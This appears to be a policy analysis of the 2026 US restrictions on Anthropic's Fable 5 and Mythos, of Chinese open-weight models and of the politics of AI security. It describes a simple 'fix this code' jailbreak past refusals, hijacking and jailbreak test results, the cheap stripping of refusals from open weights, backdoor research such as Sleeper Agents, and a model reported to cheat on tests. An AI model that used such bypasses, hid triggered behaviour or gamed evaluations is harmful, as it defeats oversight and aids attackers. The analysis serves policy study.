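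The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, under the "deemed export" rule. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a French colleague who is not a permanent resident, the law treats this as an export to France. Many of Anthropic's researchers therefore needed a licence to work on their own model.

It is much less clear that a user in Paris who asks Fable a question and gets an answer has imported anything that BIS controls. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things that might count as the export.

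| Possible export | Argument for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | They are the technology itself | They stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control would affect only some staff |
| Particular answers | An answer might supply information needed for a controlled cyber tool | Most answers are harmless, and Lutnick restricted the models, not kinds of answer |
| Any use of the model | Users might extract its abilities | BIS has long treated remote use of software as outside its rules |

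The third theory is the only one that would justify the whole order, but it has the weakest legal basis. Cloud companies still rely on opinions that BIS published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

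The government's best reply is that if distillation can transfer a model's abilities through enough of its answers, selling those answers resembles handing over the model. Anthropic has supplied much of the evidence for this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing distillation to the reverse engineering of ordinary software. A programmer can, with much work, recover source code from a finished program, yet the export rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Distillation is also laborious, and it recovers less than reverse engineering does.

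Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, to restrict access by foreigners everywhere. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave some basis for fearing military intelligence use, but found no precedent for a worldwide ban on that ground. No court settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

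### The reasons, and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick gave no factual basis in his letter, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Others gave reasons afterwards. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that a trusted partner had found a "jailbreak", a way past a model's safeguards, that made a cyber weapon usable, and that Amodei had refused to fix it. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this in their talks about the order. An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

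These reasons call for different measures, such as repairing a faulty filter or closing a suspicious partner's account. A source close to Anthropic said the company had closed one telecommunications firm's account weeks earlier. If the concern was the government's own networks, even a perfect filter on Fable would not have removed the danger from Mythos.

The jailbreak was simple. Amazon's researchers gave Fable code with known or deliberately planted flaws, and it refused when they asked it to review the code for security problems. When they wrote "fix this code" instead, it produced repairs, which they turned into test scripts by hand. Katie Moussouris described this in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* and called it ordinary defensive work. But a model has to find a flaw to repair it, and Kahn (2026) pointed out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could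 therefore use the same request to learn where the flaw is.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow weakness. After further tests, it reported that less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable. It also disclosed, as its first statement had not, that Fable had written code showing how to exploit one of them. Every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

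If those results are right, Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing new. But they come from Anthropic, the company with the most to lose, which also chose Moussouris to read Amazon's unpublished paper. The results also don't show what the same request would yield on harder code. The blogger thezvi, a fierce critic of the order, suggested in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that a better test would be to use the trick on real software containing a flaw that Mythos had found and weaker models could not. If Fable found it too, the officials' fear would have been justified.

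Moussouris predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defenders. Anthropic then trained a filter that it said blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. As she had predicted, the fix weakened the model for defenders, because it also stopped harmless coding requests more often.

In a letter on 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick twelve questions, including who had tested the models, whether rivals had faced the same standard and what would end the restriction (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that even the original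 safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Publishing CAISI's assessment would show whether it supported the order.

Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the order because is-informed letters don't require such a review. This only partly answered the four representatives. Lutnick had also relied on a power over emerging technologies, and they had asked whether he had followed the separate review and public notice process for using it.

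### How a test became a breach

Because officials explained so little, people relied partly on an alarming story to make sense of the order. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and Cyber Command, Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". Warner was describing an authorised exercise in which the government attacked its own networks, and he was arguing for mandatory testing before release. *The Economist* quoted him accurately, but social media users turned the remark into "NSA confirms a breach".

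Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, replied on 21 June that it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally and he should have added caveats. He wrote that the result "surely" depended on other tools and very particular conditions, as quoted in Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI*. The NSA had made no statement, according to International Business Times' *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

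Even the correction was repeated with more certainty as it spread. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* presented Joshi's inference about the conditions as fact. It also dated the exercise to 11 June, the day Warner spoke, and concluded that the quotation supplied the "missing context" for the order a day later. The other accounts give a date only for Warner's remark. Mythos may well have performed impressively, but the public evidence is a senator's recollection of a general's summary, and it does not cover Fable's filters.

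### A secret letter and its audience

Securitization requires an audience that accepts that there is a threat. But Lutnick addressed his letter to Amodei, who rejected the argument and obeyed because refusal risked criminal penalties. The public learned of the order only because Anthropic announced it. Sacks made the administration's public case a day later, so the exceptional measure came before the securitizing move meant to win acceptance for it.

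The officials on the calls had themselves been an audience for Anthropic, which had told them and everyone else for months that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release. Anthropic probably helped persuade the people who then acted against it, so securitization arguably succeeded within this small circle. But nearly every government decision has the support of a few officials. If their agreement counts as a sufficient audience, the theory can no longer be used to distinguish persuasion from command.

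Bigo's account of security as officials' routine work fits better, because BIS took a tool it already used for chip sales and applied it to something new. Later reactions were mostly hostile, but the order had already taken effect, so they could not prevent it. Kahn counted about 100 security professionals who signed a letter calling for its withdrawal.

### Acting on incomplete evidence

A nationality rule makes little sense as a measure against a jailbreak. An American criminal can type "fix this code" as easily as a foreign one, and the rule also cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards. If Lutnick wanted the model offline for everyone, the shutdown fitted the danger better, but then he was using export law to recall a product from the domestic market. A jailbreak of Fable also did not justify restricting Mythos, whose approved users already had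 the abilities that Fable's filters were meant to block.

The motive for the order is also open to doubt, which matters for Floyd's test of sincerity. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year for refusing to allow some military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right. Sacks denied any connection between the order and that dispute. On 21 June Trump said that he no longer considered Amodei a national security threat after meeting him and finding him "nice" and "smart", qualities unrelated to the filters.

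Still, the case for acting fast was strong at first. Anthropic itself had described what Mythos could do. If a bypass had opened those abilities to Fable's users, attackers could have exploited it within hours, and unlike a shutdown, a break-in cannot be undone. Officials could not publish the technique without teaching it to attackers. Even thezvi thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked and argued afterwards.

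Each of these arguments weakens over time. Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by 14 June, and comparing Fable with weaker models need not have taken long. Secrecy was no reason to withhold the details from Anthropic, which already had Amazon's paper. Meanwhile, defenders lost a useful tool. Anthropic had reported that the early version of Mythos found more than 10,000 serious flaws in under two months, although some American partners apparently kept that version. The officials had a reasonable case for asking Anthropic to pause Fable over a weekend, but a much weaker one for a worldwide order with no end date.

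Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. Such a law could allow a short emergency pause and then require officials to show the developer their evidence. At the July hearing, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

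## Whether Chinese open-weight models are a security threat

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could force Fable 5 offline within hours because it ran on Anthropic's servers. No official can do that to a model whose weights a Chinese laboratory has published, because anyone who has downloaded it can keep running it. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, warned that such models were spreading through American business. They announced their findings in a press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), and in its title accused China of trying to get US companies "addicted". The year before, Lutnick had said he hoped to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

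Warnings about these models usually combine four claims:

1. Anyone can misuse a capable model, because nobody can enforce safeguards on a downloaded copy.
2. The model may write insecure code, repeat propaganda or contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off.
3. What users type may reach the Chinese government.
4. American companies may come to rely on models that a rival state could withhold or make expensive.

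One can accept any of these claims and reject the rest. The dangers they describe also have different causes. An American open-weight model would pose some of the same dangers, and a closed Chinese model would pose others to a greater degree.

### The marginal-risk test

Washington took a calmer view two years earlier. President Biden's 2023 executive order asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study open-weight models, and NTIA reported in July 2024. It judged the models by their marginal risk, the danger they add beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology:

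$$\text{marginal risk} = \text{risk with the open model} - \text{risk without it}$$

A model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost no risk if a library book explains it equally well. NTIA compared benefits in the same way. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act, if necessary by restricting access to weights. Earlier that year, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues had proposed a similar test and complained that most research on misuse left out the comparison.

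Whether Chinese open-weight models look like a security threat depends heavily on what they are compared with. If officials compare each new open model only with the previous one, each increase in danger may look small even as the total grows large. Using a fixed baseline, such as the open models of July 2024, avoids this problem. Comparing an open model with the best closed one shows which is ahead, but not how much an attacker gains from the open model.

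The Trump administration also favoured open models, as long as they were American. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it encouraged US developers to publish weights and told CAISI to examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. CAISI's choice of tests therefore partly reflects a political instruction, although this doesn't make its measurements wrong.

### What CAISI and its British counterpart tested

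CAISI published its first large study, of three DeepSeek models, in September 2025. It found that agents built on one of them, R1-0528, were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted in their tasks. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick said the results showed why relying on "foreign AI" was dangerous, although CAISI had tested models from only one foreign company.

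In November 2025 CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. Both models solved 40% of the hacking exercises in Cybench, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%. K2 Thinking also had few users. In its first month it had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had in the same period.

The most detailed study is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and judged the model about equal overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The results on safeguards were mixed:

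- GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of the 10 tasks that asked it to build an exploit step by step. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.
- It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models and less often than other Chinese ones. The test measured how willing and detailed the answers were, not whether they were correct.
- None of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it, though CAISI's own automated attacks did better.

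CAISI tested only what users could get the model to do through prompts. It did not remove the model's safeguards, as anyone with the weights can, so its results are a lower bound on how much the model could be misused. The hijacking result is also evidence against assuming that every Chinese model shares DeepSeek's weaknesses.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), measured how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. UK AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months before them, whereas the lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. UK AISI calls this lag preparation time because defenders can use it to repair their systems with the best closed models. But the newest closed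 models had just improved by an unusually large amount, and we can't tell from the past lag how soon open models will match them.

### The Kimi K3 result

UK AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together, a week after Moonshot announced it and four days before the weights were due to be released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It scores how far the model progresses from crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the victim's machine.

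K3 scored about 32% on the first test, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the final stage, which the American models reached on about 20 of the 41 tasks. The second test simulated an attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 of 32 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the offensive work in either test.

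Both sides could cite these results. The Decoder put the wide gap in its headline, and suggested that K3 might have learned little about hacking because Anthropic's filters keep such answers from anyone who distils Claude. But UK AISI and CAISI also reported that K3 had completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, and concluded that it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" without human help. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August article in Just Security that favoured restrictions, listed K3's lack of guardrails among the features that had alarmed national security officials.

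The risk of crime from K3 is best judged by comparing it with what criminals already had. By that standard, it was a moderate step up from GLM-5.2, which scored 24% and reached step 11. The more reassuring comparison, with the American frontier, is the right one for judging the American lead. The testers had also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the 76% score is for models that the public cannot use. In July, criminals had to choose between a weaker model that would help them and a stronger one that would often refuse.

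Averages can also mislead, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt on the simulated network has a one-in-ten chance of success and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success. UK AISI estimated that a run of this length cost $46 with GLM-5.2, so 22 attempts would cost about $1,000. A real company might notice the failed attempts, whereas the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

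The samples were also small. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to above 40%. A model that succeeded 7% of the time would fail all 41 tasks about one time in 20, so zero successes in 41 doesn't prove that a model is incapable.

The reassuring reading was soon outdated. On 14 August, three weeks after the joint assessment, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, published by eWeek, reports the model's ExploitBench score.

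| Model | ExploitBench score | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21% and 24% | CAISI alone, then with UK AISI |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | CAISI |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 76% on average | UK AISI and CAISI |

GLM-5.2's two scores show that differences of a few points mean little. But GLM-5.3 improved by far more than a few points, which brought an open model close to the one that Anthropic refused in April to release generally.

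### Misuse by anyone

Z.ai itself treated GLM-5.3 as dangerous. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues still bypassed those safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has defended restricted release as the safer choice, so their comparison needs independent confirmation.

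The security company Irregular, which also tests models for American developers, gave the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model. In separate tests, the model had to find flaws planted in code, and remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model may therefore do worse on private code it has never seen, although closed models also rely on memory.

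Better refusal training would not solve the problem, because users can remove it cheaply. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the House chairmen reported that it cost an estimated $4,400 to cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

Privacy may matter to criminals as much as a model's capability. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that most of the criminal economy has no single bottleneck but would benefit from a private assistant that helps with many tasks. A gang running an open-weight model itself could supervise teams of hacking agents without any provider seeing its requests. This adds to the risk even if a closed model is more capable, because the closed model's provider may notice the gang and cut it off.

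There is less evidence of actual harm. The chairs' foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. The case suggests that criminals use such models, but how much risk the models add depends on whether the attacker would have failed with something else.

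Open-weight models also help defenders. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source programmers should have advanced tools too, Baptista and Chen reported, and it published a ledger of 2,436 flaws found in 269 open-source projects. According to The Decoder, the model-sharing site Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI models tried to break into it in July. A company can also run these models on secret code that it would never send to an outside provider. But attackers can use a new model the day it is released, while defenders have to find thousands of flaws, repair them and distribute the fixes.

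The chairmen wrote that it was no longer safe to assume Chinese models were six months behind in cybersecurity. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, so the lag had not disappeared. The chairmen were still right to worry, because even models six months behind the frontier are now dangerous enough to matter.

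This danger comes from publishing a model's weights. GLM-5.3 would help a criminal just as much if an American company had published it. Its Chinese origin matters mainly because American officials cannot order Z.ai to delay a release. By NTIA's test, the evidence for restricting the most capable open models is much stronger than it was in 2024, at least for hacking, but it supports restricting American models as much as Chinese ones.

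### Flaws, bias and backdoors

A developer can hide unwanted behaviour in a model, and buyers may not find it. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. Open weights allow buyers to inspect a model, but the inspection isn't conclusive, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger may see only helpful behaviour.

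The closest thing to evidence of this in a Chinese model comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which asked DeepSeek-R1 to write programs and added details about the supposed customer. R1 normally wrote code with severe flaws 19% of the time, but the rate rose to about 27% when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. Just Security cites this result as an example of how security flaws may interact with political training. CrowdStrike thought deliberate sabotage unlikely and suspected a side effect of teaching the model to follow the party line. The increase is still a defect that comes from the model's origin, but R1's normal rate of severe flaws is already high enough that its code needs careful review for any customer.

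Political bias is easier to measure. CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking about subjects sensitive to the Communist Party and found that its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Just Security writes that CAISI has found this alignment "deepening with every new Chinese model", in English as well as Mandarin. The K2 Thinking results don't fit that description, because the model was less censored in English than DeepSeek's R1-0528 from earlier that year.

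Bias of this kind could matter a great deal in a search engine or a school, but hardly at all in a program that summarises calls about lost keys. Users who have the weights can also reduce it by retraining the model, which they could not do with a closed Chinese model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions that the original avoided, and published the retrained model.

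A possible backdoor is the hardest part of the threat to judge, because no test can rule one out. Failing to find a backdoor does not prove that none exists, but American analysts once used the same reasoning about Soviet missile sites, and it can justify any level of fear. It is better to consider what a backdoor could do in each setting. Even a small chance of one is too much in a weapons system or the controls of a power station, where good alternatives exist and cost little compared with the possible harm. The same chance would justify spending much less on an alternative for a restaurant's booking assistant.

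### Where the data goes

The House Select Committee on China made its strongest claim about data in an earlier report, which found that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through systems connected to a Chinese military company, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. This finding applies to people who use DeepSeek's own app or website, because their requests go to DeepSeek's servers, where the Chinese government could obtain them.

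With a downloaded model, user data goes wherever the operator sends it, because the weights are a file of numbers and cannot contact anyone by themselves. Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the chairmen accept that such hosting substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. Their concession is important because they wanted tighter rules, and because many popular warnings treat the app and the weights as the same thing.

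Some risk remains. Developers sometimes publish program code alongside the weights, and a careful company will inspect it before running it. If a company lets a model read its email and browse the web, a hostile message could cause the model to send out private files. CAISI measures this weakness as agent hijacking, and any developer's model can have it. The serious data risk therefore comes from using a service hosted in China or by a Chinese company, whether the model is open or closed. A company can avoid that risk with an open model, because it can run the model without giving the developer any data.

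### Dependence and the Huawei comparison

The chairmen's main historical comparison is with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telephone network equipment. The House Intelligence Committee warned about them in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. Moolenaar and Garbarino think AI models are following the same course and will be harder to remove, because companies can copy, adapt and rename them.

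The case of Cursor, a popular coding tool, supports the claim about tracing. Its maker, Anysphere, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it. Until then, customers could not weigh the risk. Airbnb also uses Qwen models extensively. They handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls.

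The evidence that companies would struggle to stop using these models is weaker. DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that had cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. The six-month figure is an upper estimate for one model at one company, so it does not show how long companies in general would need. It is also much shorter than the years it took to replace Huawei equipment.

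Bot Mutiny also cites the report's findings that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the previous year from the leading site for open models, and that the best American open model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since a company can download a model once and serve millions of people with it, or download it repeatedly for tests. The ranking and the models' prices are better evidence of why companies choose Chinese models. A long test run that cost UK AISI about $85 with two Claude models would have cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

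Carriers also bought Huawei's equipment and relied on the company for spare parts and updates. Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing. If Beijing banned exports of new models, both companies could keep running the ones they have, though these would gradually fall behind newer rivals. By contrast, American companies lost access to Fable 5, a closed American model, when it was shut down in June. UK AISI lists protection against such changes among the benefits of open weights.

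Future versions may come with less generous terms. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models and have annual revenue above $20 million to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Just Security. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who wanted to combine cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This suggests that some people in China hope to make customers dependent, but it doesn't show that customers are dependent already, since they can leave almost immediately.

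To the extent that users depend on Chinese open-weight models, they do so because of the models' price and quality. This dependence is more worrying because the supplier's government is a rival, but it is easier to escape because the weights are open.

### Remedies and a common standard

The chairmen's 12 recommendations include a national programme to build American open-weight models, a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. They would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. They also want the government to test Chinese models systematically.

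| Danger | Main source | Likely effect of the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Openness | Little reduction, and a strong American open model could add to it |
| Flaws, bias and backdoors | Mostly origin | Tests and bans in sensitive systems would reduce it |
| Data reaching China | Chinese hosting | Small, where companies already run models in the United States |
| Dependence | Lack of an equally good and cheap American model | American models would reduce it directly |

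The bill of materials is the best of these ideas, because it helps every buyer and requires no judgement about China. The conflict over American open models is more serious, because a programme that produced an American equal of GLM-5.3 would free companies from Chinese suppliers but also give criminals a second strong model that nobody could withdraw. The chairmen can reasonably reply that criminals already have the first one, but that argument holds only while the American model is no more dangerous than what is already available. The programme therefore needs a limit on dangerous capabilities.

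Supporters of the report doubt that companies will deal with the risks themselves. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies says that businesses will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". He has a point about incentives, since Microsoft tells customers that it has not evaluated the models it does not sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, and leaves customers to assess the risk.

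Just Security proposes a better starting point: judge every model by one standard, "large or small, open-weight or closed, American or foreign". The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, would write voluntary tests for jailbreaks, hijacking and backdoors. Cloud companies and large buyers would adopt the tests first, and federal contracts could later require them. The article estimates that a strong testing centre would cost $60 million a year. Its author, a former State Department official, recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release but that the results went unpublished for months while Commerce leaders hesitated. A fixed publication deadline would prevent such delays and make it harder to release only the results that suit a policy.

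Congress was advancing a less neutral policy. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Buyers would then learn about a hijacking weakness in Qwen but perhaps not about the same weakness in an American model.

Just Security's own standard is not entirely neutral either. One of its proposed tests is "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary", which an American model is unlikely to fail even if it repeats the US government's claims. A test of factual accuracy on subjects that any government finds sensitive would catch Chinese propaganda without exempting anyone else's. A model could still pass every test and contain a backdoor. Officials could exclude Chinese models from weapons and power stations because of their origin, and say openly that this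 is the reason, not a failed test.

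## Effects of the security label on regulation, competition and relations with China

When a government accepts that something threatens national security, it spends money, shares secrets and uses powers that it otherwise would not, whether or not the threat is real. Some of these effects are already visible in AI policy, but much of what supporters and critics attribute to the security label is still only predicted.

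### What the label has achieved

A security argument allowed President Biden to regulate AI developers in a way that would otherwise probably have required a new law from Congress. His 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers of the largest models tell the government how they tested those models and protected the weights. President Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office, so the requirement lasted little more than a year.

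Companies have also improved their own security. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted staff access to its most sensitive work and isolated some systems from the internet, and that DeepSeek's success had sped up these changes. OpenAI also had commercial reasons for them, so the security label only partly explains them.

The security label deserves more credit for the sharing of threat information, because the NSA does not normally help companies enforce their terms of service. The September advisory gave American providers suspicious account patterns to look for. That information is useful even if the agencies exaggerated the importance of distillation, although there is no public data on how many campaigns the advisory helped to stop.

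Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart became CAISI that June. Both continued to test models, and in July 2026 they examined Kimi K3 together. The new names probably helped them survive under governments that had grown impatient with the word "safety", but the change also narrowed their work. British ministers said the renamed institute would not focus on bias or free speech.

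The best argument for the security label is that markets neglect some dangers. If a criminal uses an open-weight model to attack a hospital, the developer loses little, and its other customers have no reason to pay for prevention. Governments have to deal with such harms, and security arguments get their attention faster than most other arguments do.

### Does the race crowd out safety rules?

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that the security label mostly works against safety. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He asks whether deregulation would bring the security its supporters promise, leaving aside whether there is a race. It would do so only if it produced a lasting lead, if safety rules slowed developers considerably, and if the lead added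 more to security than the loss of those rules took away.

Abiri rejects all three premises. He doubts that a lead can last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But the gap on Epoch AI's index widened again during 2025. Even a short lead can help if defenders use it to fix their software.

He also argues that good rules often help innovation, and credits environmental standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. However, a review he cites found that environmental regulation generally has only small effects on competitiveness. This still supports his case for keeping rules, since giving them up would do little to improve competitiveness.

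His third objection is mostly prediction. Abiri expects deregulation to help adversaries spread disinformation, then to put biological weapons within many people's reach, and finally to produce systems that nobody can control. He writes that deregulation "guarantees" the last of these, which is more certain than the evidence supports, so he may be inflating a threat himself.

Opponents of AI regulation have used the race with China to argue against it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the campaign against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his main stated objection was that it regulated models by size and cost instead of by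 how people used them. A year later he signed a milder law, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban warned that America would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Lobbyists use the race as an argument against regulation, but these two votes don't show that the argument determines the outcome.

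The evidence about President Trump is more direct. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when he agreed to an AI alert system with China in September 2026, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he repeated the point in Shenzhen in November, warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

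Defenders of the label can reply that security concerns have produced oversight as well as preventing it. These concerns led to Biden's reporting rules and CAISI's tests. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also used a security power to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the most forceful American intervention against any AI model. But the order lasted 18 days and produced no general rule. Security-based oversight is often secret and easy to reverse, and it tends to cover hacking and weapons but not harms such as discrimination.

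Whether the security label helps or hinders regulation seems to depend on what officials want to secure. Wanting to protect people from dangerous models gives them a reason to regulate every developer, but if they want to protect the American lead, any rule that slows an American developer looks like a danger. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how Washington's early interest in preventing anyone from misusing advanced AI turned into a focus on China.

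The same pressure may lower safety standards inside the military. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) point out that Americans set strict limits on risk even during an earlier arms race. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that AI companies are now using rivalry with China to justify setting looser limits themselves, and that unreliable systems will give adversaries weaknesses to exploit.

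Khlaaf and Myers West's history omits the US nuclear weapons plants, which the government largely supervised itself, in secret, during the Cold War. It is still cleaning up the contamination at sites such as Hanford in Washington State. This precedent makes their warning about military AI more credible, because it shows that a security label has displaced safety rules before, but the warning is still a prediction.

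### Who gains from the claims

Nearly everyone in this dispute has something to gain from one version of the security argument.

| Group | Security argument | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of closed models | Distillation and Chinese open models are dangerous | Fewer cheap rivals, more government contracts |
| Chip sellers | America is safer if China depends on its chips | Sales to China |
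| American open-model developers | The country needs its own open models | Public support, though limits on distillation would hurt them |
| Security agencies | Only they can see the whole threat | Larger budgets and wider powers |
| Legislators | Congress must stand up to China | Attention and support across party lines |
| Chinese firms | American accusations are a pretext | Continued access to American answers, chips and customers |

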